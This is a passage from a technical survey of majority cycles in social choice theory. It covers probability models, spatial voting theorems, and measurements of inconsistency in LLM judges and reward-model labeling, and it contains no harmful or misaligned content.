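*Behavioral Social Choice* (Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, 2006) also develops methods for calculating how likely any pattern of majorities is, cyclic or not. These methods can be used to predict what a sample from a given population is likely to show (sampling theory), or to infer what the population is likely to be from a sample and an initial assumption about which distributions of opinion are plausible (Bayesian inference). They give upper and lower bounds on a pattern's probability, which the book reports are usually close together.

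These bounds are close in the running example because one comparison accounts for nearly all the risk. In a random sample of 100 residents, clinics have about a 2.7% chance of failing to beat apprenticeships, apprenticeships have about a 0.1% chance of failing to beat buses, and buses almost certainly beat clinics. The chance of seeing the whole cycle is therefore at most 100% minus the largest of these risks, or 97.3%, and at least 100% minus their sum, or 97.2%. With bounds this close, it hardly matters how the errors in the three comparisons are related. If several majorities were narrow, the bounds could be much further apart and resampling would be more informative.

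### Separating a model's inconsistency from a majority cycle

A language model can quickly answer enough questions to fill in a large table. But a cycle in its answers may come from either a real cycle in the population's majorities or the model's inconsistency. Most measurements of this inconsistency come from research on models used as judges, which compare two texts and pick the better one. Predicting what most people would choose is a different task, but similar errors can affect both.

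One such error is position bias. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) swapped the order of the two texts and found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset, while the newer GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% in another. A researcher should therefore ask about each pair in both orders and record a contradiction as a tie. A researcher can also try several wordings and distrust any result that depends on one of them. Rewording is better for finding unreliable answers than for fixing them, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six prompt templates did little to make judges' preferences more consistent.

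Contradictions are more common when the options are close. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on 27,367 pairs in both orders. The winner changed in 37% of pairs where the model gave its choice a probability below 50%, and in 11% where the probability was between 50% and 70%. The winner never changed in the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 95%.

Brocai and Becker (2026) found much the same in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, which tested six models on comparing school texts and student essays. When they treated contradictory answers as ties, every model had a strict cycle in 0.0% of triples. Instead, in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the model and the texts, the model treated A and B as tied and B and C as tied, but preferred one of A and C to the other. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

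Other studies have found strict cycles at very different rates. In a complete comparison of 80 responses, JEV produced 639 cycles among 82,160 triples, or 0.8%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles on long answers to questions in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three competitors were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies use different texts and treat ties differently. *TrustJudge* (2025) checks sets of four and five responses, which have more chances to contain a cycle than sets of three.

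A low average can also hide serious problems with particular questions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle among their summaries. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic, close to the maximum of 20 for eight options. Anyone using a model to study public opinion should therefore check consistency separately for each policy question.

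Averaging over many questions seems to remove much of this inconsistency. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found no cycles in the overall results among 20 models after averaging over many instructions and both orders, even though the judge's individual decisions contained some. A real majority cycle should remain when questions about the same policies are repeated, because it doesn't depend on the order or wording, but so should a cycle caused by a stable bias in the model.

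The only way to tell these apart is to compare the model's answers with human data. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that asking in both orders is enough to measure position bias, but that a judge's answers alone can't separate its other biases from real differences between the options. A researcher can start with pairs that good surveys cover and check whether the model picks the same winners by similar margins. JEV's preferences were consistent in direction for 98% of ordered triples, but only 80% met a stricter test that also takes the strength of the preferences into account, so a model can identify majorities correctly and still be a poor guide to their size.

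Sets of three policies that the public clearly ranks are particularly useful to include, because any cycle in the model's answers there must be false. Suppose a model names the right majority for 90% of pairs and its errors are independent. It will then report a cycle for 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of the triples that the public ranks consistently, and will correctly reproduce 0.9³, or 73%, of the real cycles. If only 1% of triples are really cyclic, about 8% of the cycles in the model's answers will be real. If 30% are, about 78% will be. In practice, errors are probably more common where the public's margins are small. Even so, a cycle in the model's answers should be much more convincing on the kinds of questions where real majorities often form cycles.

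## How often cycles appear when opinions are modelled as random

Social choice theorists first estimated the frequency of majority cycles by assuming that people pick their rankings at random according to some rule, and calculating how often a cycle would result. The answers range from a few per cent to near certainty, depending on the number of people, the number of options and the rule.

### Three options under impartial culture

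The most widely used rule is impartial culture, in which each person independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so each ranking has a one in six chance of being drawn.

Three voters can then hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of these results needs at least two votes, so at least six are needed in all. A voter with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the results, so all three voters must support exactly two. This happens only if one voter ranks the options ABC, one BCA and one CAB, which can occur in six ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, or 5.6%.

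With very many voters, each margin is the sum of a great many small random contributions and so follows a bell curve. Three comparisons have eight possible patterns of winners, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. If the comparisons were independent, each pattern would have a chance of one in eight, and a cycle would appear 25% of the time. But they aren't independent. Only the ranking ABC supports both "A over B" and "B over C", and only CBA opposes both. The other four rankings support one step and oppose the other. The correlation between the two margins is therefore (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3, and the same holds for every other pair of steps in the cycle. A standard formula for three bell-curve variables with these correlations then gives

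chance of a cycle = 2 × [1/8 − (3/4π) × arcsin(1/3)] ≈ 8.8%

In *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, Harrison-Trainor (2020) does an equivalent calculation and finds that each of the two cycles has a chance of about 4.4%, and each of the six rankings about 15.2%. Each cycle is less likely than each ranking because every voter's own preferences are consistent, and this consistency partly carries over to the majority preferences.

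The chance of a cycle is close to this figure even in small electorates. With 15 voters it is already 8.2%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) finds that the limiting value is very accurate for odd numbers of voters. The results differ for even numbers because ties are possible.

When impartial culture produces a cycle, the majorities in it are extremely narrow. The typical margin, as a share of the voters, is about one divided by the square root of their number, which is a tenth of a percentage point for a million voters. In a large city, impartial culture would practically never produce margins of 20 to 50 points like those in the running example.

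### More than three options

The chance that there is no Condorcet winner grows with the number of options. The table uses probabilities that Harrison-Trainor compiled from earlier work.

| Options | 3 voters | 7 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 31.8% | 36.9% |
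| 8 | 27.1% | 35.9% | 41.5% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 48.9%. Each extra option adds a possible winner, but it also adds a rival that every other option has to beat, and the second effect is larger. The American economist Jerry Kelly conjectured in the 1970s that the chance of a winner always falls as either options or voters are added. Kim and Shin (2026) proved this for odd numbers of voters in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*. With three or more voters, each added option makes a Condorcet winner strictly less likely, and with three or more options, so does each added pair of voters.

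Cycles of any kind are more common than the table suggests, because some occur among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Ten options contain 120 sets of three. With very many voters, each set has an 8.8% chance of being cyclic, so on average 10.5 of them are cyclic. A Condorcet winner still exists slightly more than half the time.

### When every division of opinion is equally likely

Theorists also use a model called impartial anonymous culture, which makes the division of the whole population random, rather than each person's ranking as in impartial culture. With three options, there are six possible rankings, so a population is described by six shares. The model treats every set of shares that adds up to 100% as equally likely. It is called anonymous because it depends only on how many people hold each ranking, not on who they are. In a large population, the probability of a cycle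 under this model is 1/16, or 6.25%. Liu and colleagues found about 6% by simulation.

The two figures are similar but measure different things. Under impartial culture, the population is perfectly balanced, and a cycle arises by chance when voters are drawn from it. Under the second model, the share of people who prefer A to B typically differs from one half by about 19 percentage points, so most majorities are clear. The 6.25% is the fraction of all possible populations whose own majorities form a cycle, as they do in the city in the running example.

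A third model independently draws the number of people who hold each ranking, with every number up to some maximum equally likely. Cycles then appear at least 11/120 (about 9.2%) of the time. None of these models was built from data on what people prefer, and the calculations don't show which is closest to real opinion.

### Why 8.8% is closer to a ceiling than a forecast

Impartial culture is unrealistic, since some options are usually more popular than others. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, showed that it can overstate the chance of a cycle. Their result applies to three options and ever larger random samples from a population. People may be indifferent between options, but each person's preferences must be consistent. The population's majorities must also be transitive, meaning that if at least as many people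 prefer A to B as the reverse, and the same is true of B and C, then it is true of A and C. Under these conditions, no population gives a higher chance of a cycle in the sample than impartial culture does.

The proof has two steps. First, if any of the three pairs of options is not exactly tied in the population, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows, because a large enough sample reproduces every majority in the population and the remaining ties can't complete a cycle. Second, among populations where all three pairs are exactly tied, the chance is highest when all six strict rankings are equally common. The number of people who are indifferent among all three options doesn't affect this, as long as some people have a preference.

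An earlier simulation illustrates the second step. It let voters rank options as equal and treated every possible ranking as equally likely. With three options and 1,000,001 voters, allowing ties lowered the chance of a cycle from 8.8% to 5.6%. The study presented this as evidence that more realistic preferences explain why cycles are rarely seen. Tsetlin and colleagues reply that any departure from impartial culture, realistic or not, would have lowered the figure, so a lower figure is not evidence that a model describes voters well.

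For more than three options, the result is only a conjecture, which Tsetlin and colleagues support mainly with symmetry arguments. The result also fails for samples of a fixed size. Suppose 50.2% of people rank the options ABC, 24.9% rank them BCA and 24.9% rank them CAB. The population's majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but A leads C by only 50.2% to 49.8%. In a random sample of 1,001 people, C beats A about 45% of the time, which creates a cycle because the other two majorities are about 75%. In a sample of 1,000,001, this happens about 0.003% of the time.

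The most important condition is that the population has no cycle of its own. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) identifies the worst case without this condition, the distribution of rankings that makes a Condorcet winner least likely for any number of options and any odd number of voters. This distribution uses only rankings that follow the same circular order from different starting points, each equally likely. With three options, these are ABC, BCA and CAB. Three voters then form a cycle whenever they draw three different rankings, which happens 22% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a winner falls towards zero. Sauermann's result refutes the social choice theorist William Gehrlein's claim that balanced preferences such as impartial culture give a general lower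 bound on that chance.

The 8.8% is thus an upper limit on how often three-way cycles arise by chance in large samples from populations that don't already contain one. For most questions, the actual rate is probably far lower. If three options have consistent margins of one percentage point in the population, a random sample of a million people will almost never show a cycle, because its typical error is about a tenth of a point. But the limit doesn't apply to a population like the one in the running example, where people's actual preferences produce the cycle.

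### Small panels that judge many responses

Most of this research concerned elections with many voters and few candidates. Training a language model often involves only a few people, usually called labelers, who compare responses to a prompt, and the model can produce any number of these responses. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (2025) calls this case "diametrically opposite" to that of a large electorate.

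Liu and colleagues study it in a paper that the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted. They want to know how often a cycle will appear because a reward model, which gives each response a single number, cannot reproduce one. Their first theorem assumes impartial culture. With at least three labelers and n responses,

chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of labelers. The chance that the majorities are free of cycles therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

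A short argument shows why, at least for odd panels. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent under impartial culture, because a labeler's order within one group gives no information about the order within another. With three labelers, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, and Kim and Shin's result means that larger odd panels have a higher chance. The probability that no group forms a cycle is therefore at most 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. This upper bound is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, since 30 responses contain 4,060 sets of three and the calculation includes only ten of them.

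The second theorem drops the assumption that all responses are equally good. It uses the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ. A labeler chooses a first place at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The probability of the ranking 1, 2, …, n is

λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λₙ) × λ₂/(λ₂ + … + λₙ) × … × λₙ₋₁/(λₙ₋₁ + λₙ)

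If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, for example, a labeler ranks them ABC with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3 and CBA with probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. If all the weights are equal, the model becomes impartial culture. Liu and colleagues prove that the same exponential bound holds if every weight lies between two fixed positive limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

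A Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as options are added, but the decline is slower. Sauermann showed that under impartial culture, with n options and a fixed odd number of voters, 2k − 1, the chance of a winner eventually falls in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k). With three voters, the chance falls in proportion to one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many options. Three voters choosing among 100 options have a Condorcet winner about 26% of the time. Under the circular distribution that Sauermann identified as the worst case, they have one 3% of the time.

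Liu and colleagues prove that the same rate holds, up to logarithmic factors, under the Luce model with bounded weights. If some labelers have arbitrary rankings but enough of the others follow the model, the chance of a winner still falls to zero, though the proof no longer guarantees the same rate. In a panel of 101, up to 49 labelers could have arbitrary rankings.

They call it surprising that a winner becomes unlikely even when one response has a much larger weight than the rest. Suppose one response has nine times the weight of each rival. A labeler prefers it to any particular rival 90% of the time, so a majority of three labelers prefers the rival 2.8% of the time. Against 100 rivals, the favourite therefore loses an average of 2.8 comparisons. With 101 labelers, there would have to be more than 10²⁰ rivals for the favourite to lose even one comparison on average. The theorem is correct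 for both panels, but its effect would be noticeable in practice only with the smaller one.

### What the Luce model implies for a large population

The theorems apply when the number of responses grows and the number of labelers stays fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) incorrectly states that the chance of a cycle approaches one "as the annotator pool grows". If the pool grows while the number of responses stays at three, the chance approaches only 8.8% under impartial culture, and zero under the Luce model with unequal weights.

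This second claim follows directly from the model. To find how often a labeler puts response i above response j, consider the moment when the labeler first picks one of the two. Each is chosen in proportion to its weight, whatever else remains on the list, so

probability that i ranks above j = λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ)

This probability is more than one half exactly when λᵢ is larger than λⱼ. In a very large population, the share of people who prefer i to j is almost equal to this probability, so the response with the larger weight wins each pairwise comparison. If all the weights differ, majority preferences are therefore transitive. They rank the responses by weight, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner.

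The table shows the chance of a cycle among three responses, first with equal weights and then with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Labelers | Equal weights | Weights 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 101 | 8.7% | Below 0.1% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 0% |

This explains why the constants in the second theorem have to depend on the number of labelers. With equal weights, every set of three responses has at least a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle in any odd panel of three or more labelers. With unequal weights, a larger panel makes each set less likely to form a cycle, so it takes more responses to make at least one cycle nearly certain.

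The closer the responses are, the larger the panel has to be. Suppose 100 responses have weights spread evenly between 1 and 2. The margin between neighbours in the middle of the list is about a third of a percentage point, and reducing the typical sampling error to that size would take almost 90,000 labelers. A company that asks a few hundred people to judge 100 similar responses should therefore expect cycles even if the Luce model is exactly right. These cycles would come from sampling error, so the company could remove them by asking enough people.

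The theorem gives no reason to expect a cycle when an opinion-matching model predicts a whole country's majorities on five policies, because there are few options and the population is very large. If the Luce model with unequal weights described the country's opinions, there would be no cycle.

That is not strong evidence that real populations are free of cycles, because the Luce model assumes everyone draws from the same weights, so people differ only by chance, as though each were giving a noisy report of a shared view. No set of weights can reproduce the majorities in the running example, since apprenticeships would need a larger weight than buses, buses a larger weight than clinics, and clinics a larger weight than apprenticeships.

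Dong and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which people have their own underlying preferences as well as random variation, and the combined preferences can form a cycle. Suppose each of the three groups in the running example follows its own Luce model, with weights of 100, 10 and 1 for its first, second and third choices. Apprenticeships then beat buses by 59% to 41%, buses beat clinics by 68% to 32%, and clinics beat apprenticeships by 55% to 45%. The random variation narrows the margins, but the cycle remains however many residents the city has.

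## Why cycles are expected when options differ on several issues

The random models leave out how similar policies are to each other. Someone who wants a tax rate of 30% will usually prefer 35% to 50%. Spatial models include similarity by representing each policy as a point and assuming that people prefer policies closer to their favourite. Under this assumption, cycles can't occur if policies differ on only one issue, but a Condorcet winner is very unlikely if they differ on two or more issues and can vary freely.

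### Why there are no cycles on a single line

Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on one line and each person has a favourite point, liking options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a cycle when individual preferences are single-peaked.

Majority preferences can't form a cycle among low, medium and high spending on buses if each person likes a level less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Anyone who prefers low to medium must then have a favourite below medium, and so also prefers low to high. If a majority prefers low to medium, the same people form a majority for low over high, so high can't beat low. The same reasoning about people who prefer high to medium rules out the reverse cycle. If there are no ties, longer cycles are also impossible, because each would contain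 a cycle of three.

With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Suppose five residents want to spend 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 million. The winner is 30 million, because the first three residents prefer it to any higher figure and the last three prefer it to any lower one. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that with an even number of voters, there may be a range of unbeaten levels and no outright winner.

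Three options can be arranged on a line in this way only if one of them, the middle one, is nobody's last choice. In the running example, each policy is the last choice of one group. If the 25% who rank buses last put them second instead, buses would be nobody's last choice and would beat both other policies.

Single-peakedness becomes more demanding as options are added. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single-peakedness*, note that it allows only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings of m options. That is 4 of 6 rankings for three options, but 512 of about 3.6 million for ten. They say that practically no political situation meets the condition for every voter. Majority preferences can still be consistent when some voters don't meet it.

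### A cycle on two issues

Now suppose the council can change spending on both buses and clinics. The point (2, −1) means 2 million more for buses and 1 million less for clinics. Voter 1 wants no change, (0, 0). Voter 2 wants 4 million more for buses, (4, 0), and voter 3 wants 4 million more for clinics, (0, 4). Each voter prefers policies closer to their favourite. The table shows each voter's distance from three policies.

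| Policy | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0, 1) | 1.00 | 4.12 | 3.00 |
| b = (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.47 |
| c = (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

For example, voter 2 is 4 units from policy a on buses and 1 unit on clinics, so the distance is √(16 + 1), or about 4.12. Voter 1 ranks the policies a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. These are the same rankings as in the original example, so the majorities again form a cycle. Black's result doesn't apply because the three policies don't lie on one line.

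As with the tram and the stadium, voting on each issue separately gives a result that a majority would overturn. Separate votes would leave both budgets unchanged, but voters 2 and 3 would prefer (1, 1), an extra million for each service.

The answer also depends on how the council defines the issues, even if the voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose it votes on the total increase and on the difference between the two increases (buses minus clinics). The voters' preferred totals are 0, 4 and 4 million, with a median of 4 million. Their preferred differences are 0, 4 and −4 million, with a median of 0. The council would then give each service 2 million more, which is policy c.

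### Why a Condorcet winner needs an exact balance

In 1967, Charles Plott identified the conditions under which a policy is unbeaten when there are several issues. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) lists his assumptions: preferences are smooth, the number of voters is finite, and the policy is the favourite of at most one voter. Under these assumptions, no small change can win a majority if and only if all voters with a different favourite can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move the policy in exactly opposite directions. If voters prefer policies nearer to their own favourite, each pair's favourites must lie on a straight line through the policy, on opposite sides of it. With an odd number of voters, such a policy beats every alternative, near or far.

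To see why, suppose one voter is exactly at the policy and the others are around it, with a line drawn through the policy. If more than half of all the voters are on one side, a small move in their direction will win a majority, so the two sides must balance for the policy to be unbeaten. As the line rotates, each voter it passes changes sides, which upsets the balance unless the other end passes a voter at the same moment. Every other voter therefore needs a partner in exactly the opposite direction from the policy.

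Suppose five voters have favourites at (0, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10). The centre, (0, 0), is the Condorcet winner. If the second voter moves to (10, 1), that voter no longer has an exact opposite, and there is no Condorcet winner. The policy (−0.02, 0.5), for instance, beats the centre by three votes to two. However, the centre loses only to policies less than 1 unit away, which affects how much the lack of a winner matters.

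Adding voters doesn't make this balance easier to achieve. McKelvey and his co-authors extended the result to a continuous population, where the share of people who want to move the policy in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite range. They conclude that an unbeaten policy would still be "a rare event". Broad agreement doesn't help much either. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that when there are several issues, the known conditions for avoiding cycles fail with "even a very modest degree of heterogeneity of tastes".

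An exception can occur when several people share exactly the same favourite policy, which can be unbeaten even if the others aren't evenly balanced around it. Suppose 20% of a population share a favourite, and everyone else prefers policies nearer to their own favourites. The shared favourite is unbeaten as long as the people on one side of any line through it never outnumber those on the other by more than 20% of the population.

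Small, even-numbered groups can also be stable. Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, notes that two or four voters always have an unbeaten policy when there are two issues. With 22 voters drawn at random from the same spread of opinion, the chance that such a policy exists is below 1%.

### How votes can lead from any policy to any other

If every policy loses to some other policy, cycles can extend beyond a few similar proposals. In the budget example, a series of majority votes can lead from a policy to one that every voter likes less. In the table, each policy beats the one in the row above.

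| Policy | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 | Supporters against the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | – |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| (2, −1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5.39 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| (4, 1) | 4.12 | 1.00 | 5.00 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| (−3, 1) | 3.16 | 7.07 | 4.24 | Voters 1 and 3 |

After four votes, the council has gone from giving each service an extra million to cutting bus funding by 3 million and giving clinics an extra million, even though all three voters prefer the original policy.

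Each step uses a line through two voters' favourites. The favourites of voters 1 and 2 both lie on the line where clinic spending is unchanged. The mirror image of (2, 2) across that line is (2, −2), and the two points are equally far from each favourite. Any policy between them is nearer to both favourites than (2, 2) is, so both voters prefer (2, −1) to (2, 2). Someone who controls the proposals can keep moving policy outwards by choosing among the three lines. To reach a particular policy, they move outwards until that policy would beat the current one, and then propose it.

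In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) considered votes on several issues where each person prefers policies closer to their own ideal. He proved that if every policy can be beaten by another in a majority vote, a finite series of such votes can lead from any policy to any other.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) gives a later and more general version of the result. It assumes only that preferences are continuous, meaning that a very small change in policy makes only a small difference to how much a person likes it, and that no two people have identical preferences over any small region. Except under extremely restrictive conditions, "virtually all" policies then belong to the same cycle, so the top cycle rules out almost none of them and doesn't help in choosing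 one.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem differs from McKelvey's, although people often credit him with the same result. It assumes smooth preferences and gives conditions under which policy can move along a continuous path, with a majority supporting every small change. McKelvey's paths, like the one in the table, jump from one side of the voters to the other. Miller explains that a continuous path loses majority support once it reaches the line through the supporters' favourite policies. With two issues, it therefore stays essentially within the area where no change would please everyone. In the budget example, this area is the triangle between the three voters' favourites, so a continuous path couldn't reach (−3, 1).

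### What the theorems don't show about real votes

McKelvey proved that these paths exist, but he did not prove that real decisions follow them. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) reports that some political scientists thought a science of politics was impossible if "anything can happen" under majority rule, while others were much less worried.

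Someone can lead a group along such a path only if they control the agenda and several other conditions hold. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list these conditions in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* and point out that McKelvey had recognised most of them. The person controlling the agenda must know what everyone prefers. Voters must be willing to act on very slight preferences and must vote sincerely on each question, without looking ahead to later votes. The group must be free to consider any number of proposals, however different they are. Finally, the rules must not require the last vote to include the existing policy. Many parliaments do require this, so a new policy must beat the existing one directly.

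These limits protect a committee better than they protect users of an opinion-matching model. Such a model doesn't vote strategically or tire of proposals, and a user can ask it what the population prefers. If it always names the side with more support, it does so even when people barely care about the difference. A user could then follow one of McKelvey's paths by asking a series of questions. This would work only if the model predicted each majority correctly, which is harder when the margins are small.

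### Large populations with a single centre

Gordon Tullock argued in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967) that the lack of a Condorcet winner hardly matters in a large electorate. He imagined voters' preferred positions spread evenly over a rectangle. A proposal could then beat the centre only if it was very close to it, and he expected that most voters would "feel that new proposals are splitting hairs" and want to stop.

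Later work made this argument precise. A median line has no more than half of the voters on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is the Condorcet winner, at least with an odd number of voters. If they don't, the distance from having a winner is measured by the radius r of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Any policy beats every other policy that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre.

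This severely limits McKelvey's paths when r is small, because each vote can move policy outwards by at most 2r. If r is a thousandth of the distance from the centre to the edge of opinion, it takes about 500 votes to reach the edge. The 2r limit also makes cycles rare among a handful of clearly different policies. If their distances from the centre all differ by more than 2r, the majority ranks them from nearest to furthest.

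Miller reports that in simulations that draw voters at random from a single uniform or bell-shaped distribution of opinion, the typical radius is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. The radius for a million voters would then be about a fiftieth of the radius for 400. *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, credits Tullock with conjecturing many of the results showing that decisions stay in the centre.

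Tovey proved a version of Tullock's argument for any number of issues. In Tovey's model, voters prefer policies nearer to their favourite, but they support a change only if it brings policy closer by at least some fixed amount, however small. Voters are drawn independently from a "centred" distribution, meaning that any straight cut that misses the centre leaves less than half of the population on the side away from the centre. A population spread evenly over a rectangle or in a bell curve meets this condition. As the number of voters grows, the chance that some policy is unbeaten approaches 100%. The same holds if voters can detect tiny improvements but nobody may propose a policy within a fixed distance of the current one.

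Tovey doubts that real populations are perfectly centred, and the budget example shows what can go wrong if they aren't. If each of the three voters' favourites is shared by a third of a city's residents, the radius is 1.17 million however many residents there are. The distances of a, b and c from the circle's centre differ by less than 0.3 million, so the 2r rule doesn't rule out a cycle among them. An unbeaten policy is certain to exist if residents ignore any improvement smaller than some figure above 1.17 million, but improvements of that size are not trivial.

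Splitting legislators into two clusters can also enlarge the circle. In Miller's example of 435 legislators, with 218 in one group and 217 in the other, the circle is much larger than for an evenly spread legislature and lies beside the larger group. If one legislator moved from the larger group to the smaller one, the circle would jump to the other side.

### The uncovered set

Miller proposed the uncovered set in 1980 as a way to identify options that a group can reasonably settle on even though majorities cycle. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. Each of them beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating a third option that beats that one. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered option.

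Unlike the top cycle, the uncovered set can be small when there are several issues. McKelvey showed in 1986 that, when people prefer nearer policies, the uncovered set lies within 4r of the centre of the yolk. In Miller's computer calculations, its edge was usually about 2r to 2.5r from that centre. This area is tiny for a large population spread around one centre. But in the budget example, 4r is 4.7 million, and a circle of that radius contains the favourites of all three voters and all the policies between them.

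The uncovered set limits outcomes only under some processes, such as competition between two parties or voting by people who know the whole agenda and think ahead. If a committee votes that way on an agenda fixed in advance, the result must be a policy that the existing one doesn't cover. This limit doesn't apply when someone asks an opinion-matching model a series of separate questions, because the model answers each one independently of the questions that follow. The uncovered options can also form cycles, so finding the set narrows the choice but doesn't produce a ranking.

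### Requiring 64% support

Another way to prevent cycles is to require more than a simple majority for any change. Miller describes a 1979 theorem by Joseph Greenberg showing that, with m issues and no restrictions on how opinion is distributed, an unbeaten policy is certain to exist only if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. That threshold is two thirds for two issues, three quarters for three and 91% for ten. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences are single-peaked along every straight line through the space of policies.

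Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that requiring a 64% majority eliminates all cycles, however many issues there are, if people's attitudes are similar enough. This result requires one condition on individual preferences and another on how those preferences are distributed. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave more general conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy.

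The figure is easiest to understand when people prefer nearer policies and their favourites are spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents. Everyone who prefers some alternative to the average position is on the far side of a straight cut that misses the average. With m issues, that side can hold at most

1 − (m/(m + 1))^m

of the population. This is 50% for one issue, 55.6% for two and 57.8% for three, and it approaches 63.2% as issues are added. The same limit of 63.2% applies to bell curves and other distributions that thin out steadily from a single peak. (The technical condition is that the logarithm of the density is concave.)

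Without the condition on the distribution, a 64% requirement can fail to prevent cycles. If a population is divided equally among the three favourites in the budget example, the cycles have two-thirds majorities, which exceed 64%. In Miller's example of 435 legislators in two groups, however, an unbeaten policy exists once a change needs 230 votes, or 53%. The effect of clustering therefore depends on how the clusters are arranged.

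A higher requirement also leaves many comparisons undecided. A legislature can keep its existing policy when neither side has 64%, but an opinion-matching model that followed this rule would often have to answer that the population has no clear enough preference.

### Why moral and political values may fit the theorems

Plott, McKelvey and Schofield wrote about politics and economics. Applying their theorems to moral questions is an argument by analogy, which is strongest where people weigh several separate considerations and can adjust the options freely.

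Suppose a hospital scores transplant patients on urgency, expected benefit and time spent waiting, and has to divide 100 points among these considerations. The public consists of three equal groups, each of which wants as much weight as possible on a different one. If the hospital is choosing among only four rules, one with roughly equal weights and three that each use a single consideration, the rule with roughly equal weights beats each of the others by two groups to one. The two groups whose considerations the other rule ignores prefer some weight on them to none.

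If nobody's values change but the hospital can now choose any weights, equal weights lose to a rule with 50 points for urgency and 50 for benefit. That rule loses to one with 70 for urgency and 30 for waiting, which loses to one with 40 for benefit and 60 for waiting. This last rule loses to the one with 50 for urgency and 50 for benefit, which completes a cycle. Every possible rule loses to one that takes a few points from one consideration and shares them between the other two.

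Every rule could still be beaten if the groups were less one-sided. This would happen, for example, if each group's ideal gave half the points to its main consideration and a quarter to each of the others, and people preferred rules closer to their ideal. This example assumes that people care equally about every issue, but McKelvey's 1979 theorem allows each person to weigh the issues differently.

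On moral questions, inconsistency may also arise within a single person's views. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites work by Eckersley, who uses impossibility theorems to discuss which values an AI system should follow. One of these theorems, from population ethics, shows that five plausible principles for comparing populations of different sizes can't all be true. This is a conflict among principles that one person might hold, not a majority cycle. But it suggests that some people may not rank such options consistently, whereas the spatial theorems assume that everyone does.

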